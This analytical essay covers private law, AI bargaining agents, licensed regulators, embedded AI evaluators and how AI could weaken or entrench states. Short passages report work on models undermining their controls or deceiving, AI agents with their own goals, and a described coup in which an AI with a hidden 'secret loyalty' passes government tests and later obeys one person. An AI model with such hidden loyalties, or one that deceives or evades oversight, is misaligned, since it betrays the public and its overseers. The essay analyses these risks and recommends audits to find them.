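Many libertarians expect regulation to become unnecessary because contracts, reputation, insurance and competition will do its job better. Private bodies can write rules, as chess clubs do, but it is less clear whether people who dislike the rules would obey them without a state to enforce them.

### Law as a product

The economist David Friedman proposed in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973) that even law could be private. People would hire rights enforcement agencies, much as they now buy insurance, and each pair of agencies would agree in advance on a private court to settle disputes between their customers. In a passage quoted by the Libertarian Institute, Friedman writes that systems of law "would be produced for profit on the open market".

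The agencies would also bargain over the content of the law. Econlib (2008) quotes his example of two agencies whose customers disagree about capital punishment. In it, opponents would pay up to $300,000 a year to avoid capital punishment, and supporters value it at $200,000. If the opponents' agency pays the other $250,000 to accept a court that never imposes the death penalty, both groups gain.

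Bell's *Privately Produced Law* (1991) brought this idea to the Extropians. (Hughes's history credits it to T. O. Morrow, Bell's pen name.) Bell argued that a state could hire private soldiers and police and still be a state, as long as it kept control of the law. He wanted competing legal systems instead, and noted that they had existed before. In Anglo-Saxon England, groups of ten to twelve people vouched for one another and paid each other's fines. Anyone no group would accept could hardly do business away from home, so most people had a strong reason to behave.

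Such a market might not protect enhancement, though. Bell quotes Friedman's view that it would tend to favour freedom, since most people value their own liberty far more than anyone else values controlling them. But in a 1997 message to the Extropian list, the programmer Hal Finney warned that freedoms most people despise might be too expensive to buy. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 for the right to edit their embryos, they could offer $10 million, but a million opponents who would each pay $50 to stop them could outbid them with $50 million.

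Bell's best modern evidence was commercial arbitration, in which companies pay a private judge to settle their disputes. The American Arbitration Association received 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36% more than in 1980. Caplan and Stringham argue that much more of the court system could become private if government courts stopped overruling arbitrators. But if a loser refuses to pay, someone has to be able to seize their property, and today that is normally a state court. Bell acknowledged this objection, which the legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner had made. The usual answer is that medieval merchants obeyed private courts because nobody would trade with those who didn't. The threat of losing trade works on people who want to stay in business, but it wouldn't stop someone planning to release a plague.

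Bell's own history also supports the objection, because it shows how private enforcement can turn into a state. Weak victims in Anglo-Saxon England often could not make powerful offenders come to court, so they turned to the king, who would back their claims for a fee. Kings found this business profitable and expanded it. Royal courts eventually beat their rivals because kings could subsidise their own courts with taxes and use more force. Bell sees this as the downfall of a good system.

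The economist Robin Hanson, another Extropian, took this danger seriously. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good* he proposed letting private firms choose, judge and enforce laws while a central "government" stopped them from colluding to start wars or impose tyranny. That government would need enough force to defeat a group of armed firms, so it would be a state by Weber's definition.

### The Coase theorem

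According to Hughes, More's recommended reading for Extropians included Friedman's book and a collection by the economist Ronald Coase. Coase had argued in 1960 that people could often resolve externalities by bargaining, without a regulator.

Suppose fumes from a workshop do $300 of harm a month to a neighbour, and a filter that stops them costs $200 a month. Fitting the filter saves $100 a month overall. The table shows what happens under two different laws.

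| Legal right | If bargaining is free | If making a deal costs $150 a month |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour may forbid fumes | The workshop fits the filter, because permission to pollute would cost at least $300 | The workshop fits the filter |
| The workshop may emit fumes | The neighbour pays the workshop, say, $250 to fit the filter | They make no deal and the fumes continue |

When bargaining is free, the workshop installs the filter under either law, and the law determines only who pays for it. This result is the Coase theorem, which requires clear legal rights, cheap bargaining and enforceable deals. In the bottom right cell, a deal would cost $150 to make but save only $100, so nobody makes it.

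A common argument for regulation is that bargaining is usually far too expensive when pollution affects thousands of people. That argument would be much weaker if AI made bargaining nearly free.

### Krier's bargaining agents

Seb Krier proposed a private substitute for regulation in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents in moments.

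In one of his examples, residents' agents charge delivery trucks a "clean air fee" for using their street. Suppose a truck would save $6 by taking the street, and 30 households each want 15 cents to put up with the fumes. The fee is $4.50, so the truck drives through. If another household has a child with asthma and asks for $4, the fee rises to $8.50 and the truck goes another way. A ban would stop the truck in both cases, and with no rule it would drive through in both. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, also expect AI to make such bargaining much cheaper.

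However, agents cannot decide who has the right to charge whom. Krier calls this "a constitutional choice" and would start from existing law, leaving any changes to democratic politics. He admits that the choice affects more than who pays. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does more harm than the factory gains. Krier therefore suggests public funding for poor people's agents.

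Easier communication doesn't make people honest either. Suppose a developer would pay up to $700,000 for the consent of 100 homeowners, each of whom would accept $5,000. One homeowner who asks for $8,000 adds only $3,000 to the total, which probably won't end the deal. But if they all do, the total is $800,000 and the deal fails. Krier's remedy is a voluntary club that pays every member the same price, which is meant to remove the gain from exaggerating. But a member can still raise the price by exaggerating, because a price that everyone accepts must be at least as high as the highest minimum anyone reports. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that, under fairly general conditions, if every member has a veto and only they know their true minimum, the chance of a deal shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and faster computers can't change that.

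Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, so that someone who says a house is worth $10 million pays tax on that amount. That would discourage exaggeration, but few people would volunteer to pay the tax.

Users also need to trust their agents. Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that the results depend partly on whether agents work on one platform or across several. A shopping site's agent might well steer its user towards that site's products.

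Private agreements also need enforcement. Krier would have truck owners put money aside in advance, since nobody would sue over $4.50. But an owner who never joined the system has no contract to break, and the residents need someone to stop or fine the truck. Krier accepts that contracts require state courts. He also says that a person who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and leaves that danger to the police. The state would clearly have a durable role in his system. It would stop setting many detailed rules about noise, traffic and building but would keep courts, criminal law and basic rights.

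### Hughes on unplanned markets

Hughes's more basic objection to relying on the market was that libertarian transhumanists are inconsistent. They trust the market because nobody designed it, he wrote, yet they want to replace the accidents of evolution with design. In his view, "the key to transhumanism is faith in reason, not in nature".

The charge of inconsistency holds against people who admire the market for being natural, but Hayek's argument was about how little a central planner can know. Someone who redesigns one body and knows what they want from it doesn't face that difficulty. A person can therefore favour designed bodies and unplanned markets without contradiction.

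Hughes's other point is stronger. He argued that markets are not natural, since they require laws, police, courts and planning, and that democracies, like markets, emerge from the actions of millions of people. Krier's scheme, for example, would need carefully designed rules about taxes, clubs and vetoes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, similarly call the future of such an economy "a design choice". Bell could still reply that private firms might supply the courts and police. Hughes showed that markets need these institutions, but showing that markets need a state requires an argument like Landes and Posner's.

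### Hammond's forecast

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay series, Samuel Hammond uses Coase's ideas to predict what will happen to governments if they fail to adapt. Coase explained that a company does a job itself when hiring outsiders would be too much trouble. Hammond thinks governments took on many of their jobs for the same reason. He expects people to turn to private providers for security, arbitration and product safety when AI makes those providers easy to find, check and pay.

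Easier monitoring can also enlarge the state. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the American federal bureaucracy grew in the nineteenth century as railways and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor. He still expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to private organisations, partly because constitutions limit how closely governments can watch people. For example, a suspect can refuse to give evidence to the police, while a private club can turn away anyone who refuses a face scan.

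Hammond's small-scale precedent is ride-hailing. City officials set the standards for taxis before Uber, which checks drivers through ratings and tracking. Hammond says that taxis' share of taxi and ride-hailing trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and that control of the market passed from a public commission to competing platforms. He exaggerates the shift in control, since Uber drivers in New York need a licence from the taxi commission, and in 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars and decided to set minimum pay for their drivers.

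Airports, which Hammond calls "mini, opt-in surveillance states", are a similar case. San Francisco's airport uses private security screeners, but a federal agency pays them and sets their procedures, so the government still decides what screening is required.

Hammond dated his forecasts, so we can check the earliest ones. The table covers those for 2024 to 2027, a period that has a year left.

| Forecast for 2024–2027 | Situation by late 2026 |
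|---|---|
| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | Not clearly. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI had written about half of new English-language articles. |
| News companies and Hollywood fight AI | Yes. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in 2025. |
| AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers | Partly. AI-assisted attacks increased markedly in autumn 2026, but mostly because attackers chose to use AI. |
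| Governments rush to nationalise computing and telecoms | No. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but private companies own most large data centres. |
| Websites shut out bots | Yes, to some extent. In 2025 the network company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. |

This is a fairly good record, but it provides little evidence about his main claim, that private arbitration and AI underwriters would displace courts and regulators, because he expected this only in 2032–2035. He also predicted grey markets in medicines and state laws that bypass the FDA in the same period. The peptide trade and Montana's clinic law are early examples, but so far the cause has not been the large backlog of AI-designed drugs awaiting approval that he expected.

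Hammond forecasts that by the 2040s many American cities will have become company towns with checkpoints at the city limits. But Hammond, a former anarchist, does not think a world without governments would last. Small competing jurisdictions would be open to conquest, so they would merge, agree on common laws and become states again.

### Próspera

Próspera, the zone in Honduras where Minicircle sells its gene therapy, is among the most ambitious attempts at private government so far. It exists under a 2013 Honduran law that let investors run special zones. Próspera has its own commercial rules, taxes and arbitration centre, where retired American judges can hear disputes, but Honduran criminal law still applies. A company there can follow another country's regulations or propose its own, usually with insurance against harm.

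A new Honduran government opposed the zones, and Congress unanimously repealed the law in April 2022. Próspera's American parent company argued that it had a 50-year guarantee of legal stability. It brought a claim for almost $11 billion, about two-thirds of Honduras's annual budget, before an arbitration centre linked to the World Bank. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

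Próspera kept operating. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's objection that the company should have gone through Honduran courts first, but had not decided the claim itself by the end of that year.

Two companies can make a binding deal because a court can enforce it, but no higher authority can make a government keep its word. Krier mentions this problem, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. Próspera needed Honduras to create it, and its founders tried to solve the problem with treaties that let foreign investors sue the country. If the investors win and Honduras refuses to pay, they will have to ask courts in other countries to seize its property, so Próspera also depends on other states for protection.

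### Insurers

An insurer has good reason to act like a regulator, because it pays for accidents. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began insuring and inspecting boilers in 1866, long before most American states had rules for them. But owners could choose not to buy insurance. Massachusetts adopted a compulsory boiler code in 1907, two years after an explosion and fire at a shoe factory killed 58 people.

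Some insurers are trying to do the same for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, sets a safety standard for AI agents, has products tested against it and arranges insurance for those that pass. Larger insurers have been more cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies.

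Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, and $130 million will be enough to pay them in almost every year. But if all the companies use the same AI model and a single fault would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 claims, totaling $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

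Insurance may work well for ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot promising a customer the wrong refund. It still relies on courts, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to insure itself. For disasters whose damages would exceed a company's assets, someone also has to make insurance compulsory or forbid the activity.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private firms regulate AI with a government in charge. In their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government sets the required results, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve those results. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators. The government checks the regulators' work and can take away their licences.

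The plan could help a government that can't hire enough experts or keep its rules up to date. Competing regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and better tests, but AI companies would have a reason to hire the most lenient one. Banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that soon collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to stop this by checking results. That is feasible for common accidents but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator keeps the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, while a bad one lets it rise to 1%. The good regulator has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the bad one has a 90% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records, so it would have to examine their methods, and for that it would need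 the experts it had hoped not to hire.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their offices, partly to meet the White House Accord's promise of independent audits. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

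A company under private review can still remove a great deal of evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the missing evidence.

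Anthropic had more power over an earlier assessment, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The terms let the company veto publication or redact anything, but it did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Evaluators with deeper access see more secrets, so the company has more to remove.

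The evaluators have been willing to disagree with the company they evaluate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI offers narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed task. The organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*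 (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but thinks it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access may prevent Apollo from firmly concluding whether the models can act against users.

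Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with banks because Anthropic can withdraw any authority that METR has. He also points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is right. An American bank that shuts out its examiners can lose its charter, and obstructing them is a crime, but an AI company that dismisses its evaluators might suffer bad publicity and annoy the White House.

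California law already gives the evaluators some indirect support. A 2025 statute lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large AI developer for each violation, including false statements about catastrophic risk. An evaluator who published evidence against such a statement could give the attorney general a reason to investigate. But a company could still end its evaluators' access without paying a fine, as long as it was honest about doing so.

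## What the technologies do to the state itself

Governments use powerful technologies as well as regulate them, which affects how well they can enforce their rules and how many people they have to keep happy. A police force with good AI can watch more people with fewer officers, and a tax office may be able to collect more money from fewer taxpayers. Plans to have inspectors, insurers or evaluators control these technologies usually treat the government behind them as fixed.

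### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson, the economists who developed the model of revolt, described a balance between state and society in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They call the state Leviathan, after the sea monster Thomas Hobbes used as its symbol. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect anyone's rights. A despotic Leviathan does as it likes because nobody can resist it. People are free only in the corridor between the two, where the state can enforce its rules and society can make the state obey rules too.

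The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and because a new technology can suddenly give one of them an advantage. Bullock and colleagues give the example of industrialisation, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies kept their balance partly by introducing social security and formal collective bargaining.

Faster change leaves less time for such repairs. Suppose a country stays free as long as neither the state nor society is more than one and a half times as powerful as the other. If the two start level, and the state's power grows by 3% a year while society's grows by 2%, the country leaves the corridor after about 42 years. If AI raises these rates to 30% and 20%, it leaves after about five years. Nobody can measure power this precisely, but a country could leave the corridor even if AI made both sides much stronger.

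Bullock and colleagues think AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. They look for its effects in what officials decide, how agencies are organised, and how citizens tell a government what they want.

### Decisions without officials

A government can regulate only what it can observe, and observing people has always been expensive. Police used to look through camera recordings after a crime, but software can now study every feed as it arrives. Bullock and colleagues warn of "perfect enforcement", in which the state punishes every small offence under laws that were tolerable only because officers used their judgement. For instance, drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police mostly let them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the American road safety regulator objected, and in 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable the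 feature. Strict enforcement could also help by showing legislators which laws need rewriting.

Taking officials out of decisions can also produce false accusations on a large scale. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It often took a person's income for the year and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming unemployment benefit. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Legal challenges ended the scheme, but this took more than three years.

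Better AI might make fewer such mistakes. The US Internal Revenue Service has software that automatically starts audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a more capable system could take personal circumstances into account and handle the complicated returns of the rich.

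Few agencies have got that far. Bullock and colleagues report that the US government's 2023 inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI, mostly for processing data or helping officials make decisions, and that it did not yet include agents that carry out varied and complex tasks on their own. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses. These totals count a translation tool and a fraud detector equally, so they are weak evidence of how much power has passed to software.

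Even an accurate model may change very little. Bullock and colleagues cite a field trial in which an Indian tax authority used one to find companies that existed only on paper. Inspectors confirmed that companies the model flagged did not exist, but the authority acted against them slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

### Agencies with few people in them

Weber described the ideal bureaucracy as a hierarchy of trained officials who follow written rules and keep records. Researchers use the term "system-level bureaucracy" for an agency in which software handles the cases and few officials deal with the public. Bullock and colleagues go much further and imagine a single AI system that runs a whole agency and copies itself whenever there is more work. It could be faster and more consistent than any human staff, but unless someone designed it otherwise, very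 few people would control it.

Human officials slow a government down, but they can also refuse to do something wrong. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all 100 comply and keep quiet is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If software does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance is 77%. Real officials influence one another, and many people kept quiet about He Jiankui's experiment, so 0.6% is probably too low. Still, it is hard to dispute that an illegal order is more likely to succeed when it needs fewer people.

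Developers could train an AI system to refuse illegal orders as well. But whoever can retrain the system decides what it refuses, and a government that wanted obedience would have to win over only one company instead of thousands of officials.

### Votes cast by software

AI could give citizens a more frequent say in government. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", models of individual citizens that could answer consultations or even vote for them. Researchers have so far built only rough versions, using a person's demographic details and some stated preferences. Bullock and colleagues think that if a twin matched its owner's views 99% of the time, it would be reasonable to let it represent an owner who lacked the time or knowledge to take part. They also worry that someone could manipulate the twins, and that people who delegate their politics may lose something valuable.

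Even if twins were 99% accurate, their errors could decide a close election. If 10 million people voted through twins, 100,000 votes would be wrong. Errors in both directions would mostly cancel out, but if all the twins ran on one company's model and it was slightly biased towards one party, most of the errors could favour that party. If all 100,000 votes moved from one party to another, the margin would change by 200,000 votes, or two percentage points, which is more than the roughly 1.5 points by which Donald Trump won the American popular vote in 2024.

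### When private actors move first

If companies and individuals adopt AI faster than governments do, the greater danger is an "absent Leviathan", a state that cannot keep up with what it is supposed to govern. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use AI to create false identities and financial arrangements that ordinary analysis cannot untangle. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also produce more activity than any government agency can follow. As people lose faith in the state, they may turn to private providers, as in Hammond's forecast.

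The legal scholar Veitch thinks in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that the law is losing all control over AI, in dictatorships as much as in democracies. Autonomous software is not a legal person, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. He also argues that governments are becoming mere customers. In 2021 an executive at the data company Palantir said its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system".

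Veitch's legal argument is too strong. Software is not a legal person, but neither is a dog, and a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite. It can also make a company pay for harm caused by software it runs. Veitch's point about governments as customers is more serious. A government that cannot collect taxes or plan a military operation without one company's software will hesitate to punish that company. But the company may also fear losing its largest customer, so the dependence may be mutual.

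### A state that can manage without its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on whom a state needs than on how strong it is. States have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so even rulers who cared little about their subjects had reasons to educate them and give them some say. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Even a totalitarian government needs police officers willing to carry out its orders.

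AI could take over all of this work without anyone plotting against the public. A government might automate its army because a rival was doing so, and automate its offices because software costs less than staff and does not form factions. People might live well and keep voting, but have less and less influence over what the government did. In the worst case, officials would come to see the public as a nuisance, and laws would be too complicated for any human to follow.

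Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing the profits from AI and sharing the money, only shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend for their income on a government that hardly depended on them. The table shows an imaginary economy that taxes labour at 30% and capital at 20%.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 300 |
| Labour's share of output | 60% | 10% |
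| Tax from labour | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 54 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 69% | 14% |

If every worker refused to pay taxes before automation, the government would lose more than two-thirds of its revenue. After automation, it would lose a seventh and still have about twice as much money as it had before automation.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the welfare state. Governments built it partly to prevent socialist revolutions, so an elite that no longer needed or feared workers would have little reason to maintain public education or pay for a basic income. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

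### Taxes, soldiers and cameras

The American tax base does not yet look like the right-hand column. In the 2025 financial year, individual income taxes provided about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, while corporate income tax provided less than a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of national output at about 60% and call it remarkably stable. An official measure that covers only non-farm businesses had fallen to about 54% by late 2025, its lowest since records began in 1947. Most of that decline happened too early for AI to have caused it.

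Oil-rich countries are the nearest existing example of states that can do without their citizens' taxes. Political scientists call them rentier states. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. A state that already answers to its citizens may therefore continue to do so when it no longer needs their money. But even oil states have needed people as soldiers and officials, so they test only part of the argument.

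Armies still need people too. By 2025 drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine, but in 2024 the country had lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of soldiers.

The evidence on surveillance is more worrying. In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found governments using AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. They included 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies, so owning the technology does not make a state despotic, though it can help one that already is. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest.

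Protests are more common in good weather, but the study found that this effect was weaker in places that had bought more of the technology. The technology therefore seems to have reduced protest, although Chinese police had many other ways to do that.

### Why leaders provide public goods

Goldstein and Salib think that pessimists about AI underrate markets and democracy. They point out that Marx saw real problems in early industrial economies, including pressure on wages and the concentration of wealth, but did not foresee that democracies would respond with the welfare state. They expect voters who lose their jobs to AI to demand redistribution, and politicians to provide it.

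Part of their case rests on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a role in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the part whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a democracy, W is about half of a very large S. In a dictatorship with sham elections, S may be just as large, but W may include only some generals and officials. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

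Suppose a country has a million people, all of them in the selectorate, and a budget of $1 billion. The leader can spend it on a public good worth $3,000 to each person or divide it among the winning coalition.

| Size of winning coalition | Each supporter's share of the cash | Value of the public good to each supporter | Supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 | Cash |
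| 100,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | Cash |
| 500,001 | About $2,000 | $3,000 | Public good |

If the budget is R and the public good is worth b to each person, supporters prefer the public good to an equal share of the budget when their number, W, exceeds R/b, which is 333,333 here. A democratic leader therefore provides the public good even if they don't care about anyone's welfare, because a rival who offered it would otherwise win.

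A leader with a small coalition does not have to hand over all the cash. If a rival would choose 1,000 new supporters at random, someone who deserts the leader has a 1-in-1,000 chance of receiving $1 million, worth $1,000 on average. If the rival promises the public good instead, the deserter gets $3,000. The leader can beat both offers by paying each supporter slightly more than $3,000, at a total cost of about $3 million, and keep the other $997 million.

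### When the machines obey the leader

Selectorate theory explains what a leader does with a coalition of a given size, but that size could change. A president who loses an election normally has to leave because officials, judges and soldiers would stop obeying. If machines did those jobs and obeyed the president, the coalition might shrink from 500,001 voters to the 20 people who controlled the machines, and elections could continue without affecting who governed. Those 20 people would be hard to replace and could demand a great deal of money, but the president would not need to spend money on clean water to stay in power.

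Goldstein and Salib consider whether governments will use AI to make revolt impossible. They answer that the AI agents might have goals of their own, so leaders would have to bargain with them, which might lead to generous payments to the agents but not necessarily to humans. They also suggest that cheap, powerful weapons could make citizens more dangerous to their rulers. A government that feared such weapons might share more of its wealth, but it might also introduce Bostrom's preventive policing.

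Goldstein and Salib's argument about revenue is better. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work on rentier states Kulveit and colleagues use, described income that comes from abroad and takes few citizens to collect. Taxes on AI would come from owners at home, who could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. If millions of people owned AI systems, the state would still depend on them. Goldstein and Salib complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about who will own the AI. They think that if one private company owned all of it, voters could easily tax or expropriate the company because it would have so few owners.

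This works if votes still decide who governs and the government does not depend on the company's goodwill. A government would struggle to expropriate a company whose software ran its police. If the government owned the only powerful AI, the country would resemble a Gulf oil state much more than Norway. An owner's threat to stop production is also weak against a government whose automated police can seize the machines.

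Goldstein and Salib add that redistribution would keep people in control of the economy, since companies would have to make what people wanted to buy. That is probably right, but a government that doesn't need its citizens can stop the payments. In this scenario people rely on their right to vote to protect their income, so it matters a great deal what protects that right.

AI could also weaken the vote directly. Goldstein and Salib warn that if each AI agent could vote, people could mass-produce voters who shared their opinions. At $10 per agent, $1 billion would buy 100 million votes. Americans cast about 155 million in 2024. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI agents that merely serve a particular person, and limiting the combined vote of any others to a fixed share of the total.

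### Institutions that never change

Caplan saw changes of ruler as a weakness of past tyrannies, and the risk they pose to a regime adds up over time. If a new ruler takes over every 20 years and each has a 10% chance of abandoning the regime's aims, those aims have an even chance of lasting about 130 years.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove this source of change. An institution could write its aims into AI systems, have them do all its important work, and check them regularly against stored copies of the originals. Suppose it keeps five copies, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of corruption in a given year, and each year replaces any copy that differs from the majority. The aims are in danger only if at least three copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 10 × (1/1,000)^3, or one in 100 million.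 A mistake shared by all the copies would be a greater danger than random errors. Finnveden and colleagues still think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Their argument assumes that no outsider can overthrow the institution. For that, the institution would need "uncontested military and economic dominance", a phrase Goldstein and Salib quote. They reply that no institution in history has had such dominance, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. They see no obvious way for such an institution to arise if democracies develop advanced AI first, because groups with different values would have little reason to give up their power permanently.

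A small group might act without everyone's agreement, however. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how someone could stage a coup using an AI system with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden instruction to serve that person. The system might pass a government's tests, enter military use and then obey that person in a crisis. The essay recommends audits designed to find such instructions.

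A coup of this kind would capture one country, and other countries could still defeat or outcompete it. Rivalry between states therefore makes a permanent tyranny less likely.

### How fast the state changes

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think all of this will take longer than many people in the AI industry expect. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will not benefit until the drugs get through clinical trials, which take years. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

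Kapoor and colleagues value institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. In their medical example, reform means asking how to make drug testing faster without making it less safe. They contrast their position with that of many AI executives, who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and that of many defenders of existing professions and rules, who want technology to adapt to those professions and rules. They also want society to put more effort into withstanding harm from AI, since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

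The Indian tax trial supports them, because the department failed even though the model worked. But governments can move quickly when their leaders feel threatened, as Chinese authorities did when they bought facial recognition after unrest. States may therefore automate surveillance sooner than public services.

Slow change would make a sudden coup less likely, but it would not rule out the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could take decades and in which each step looks sensible. Slow change would, however, give citizens time to demand protections while the government still needs their work and taxes. For example, they could insist that a human judge approve every search of a person's private data. The law would also have to limit how many requests a judge could handle in a day, or judges would end up approving whatever the software proposed.
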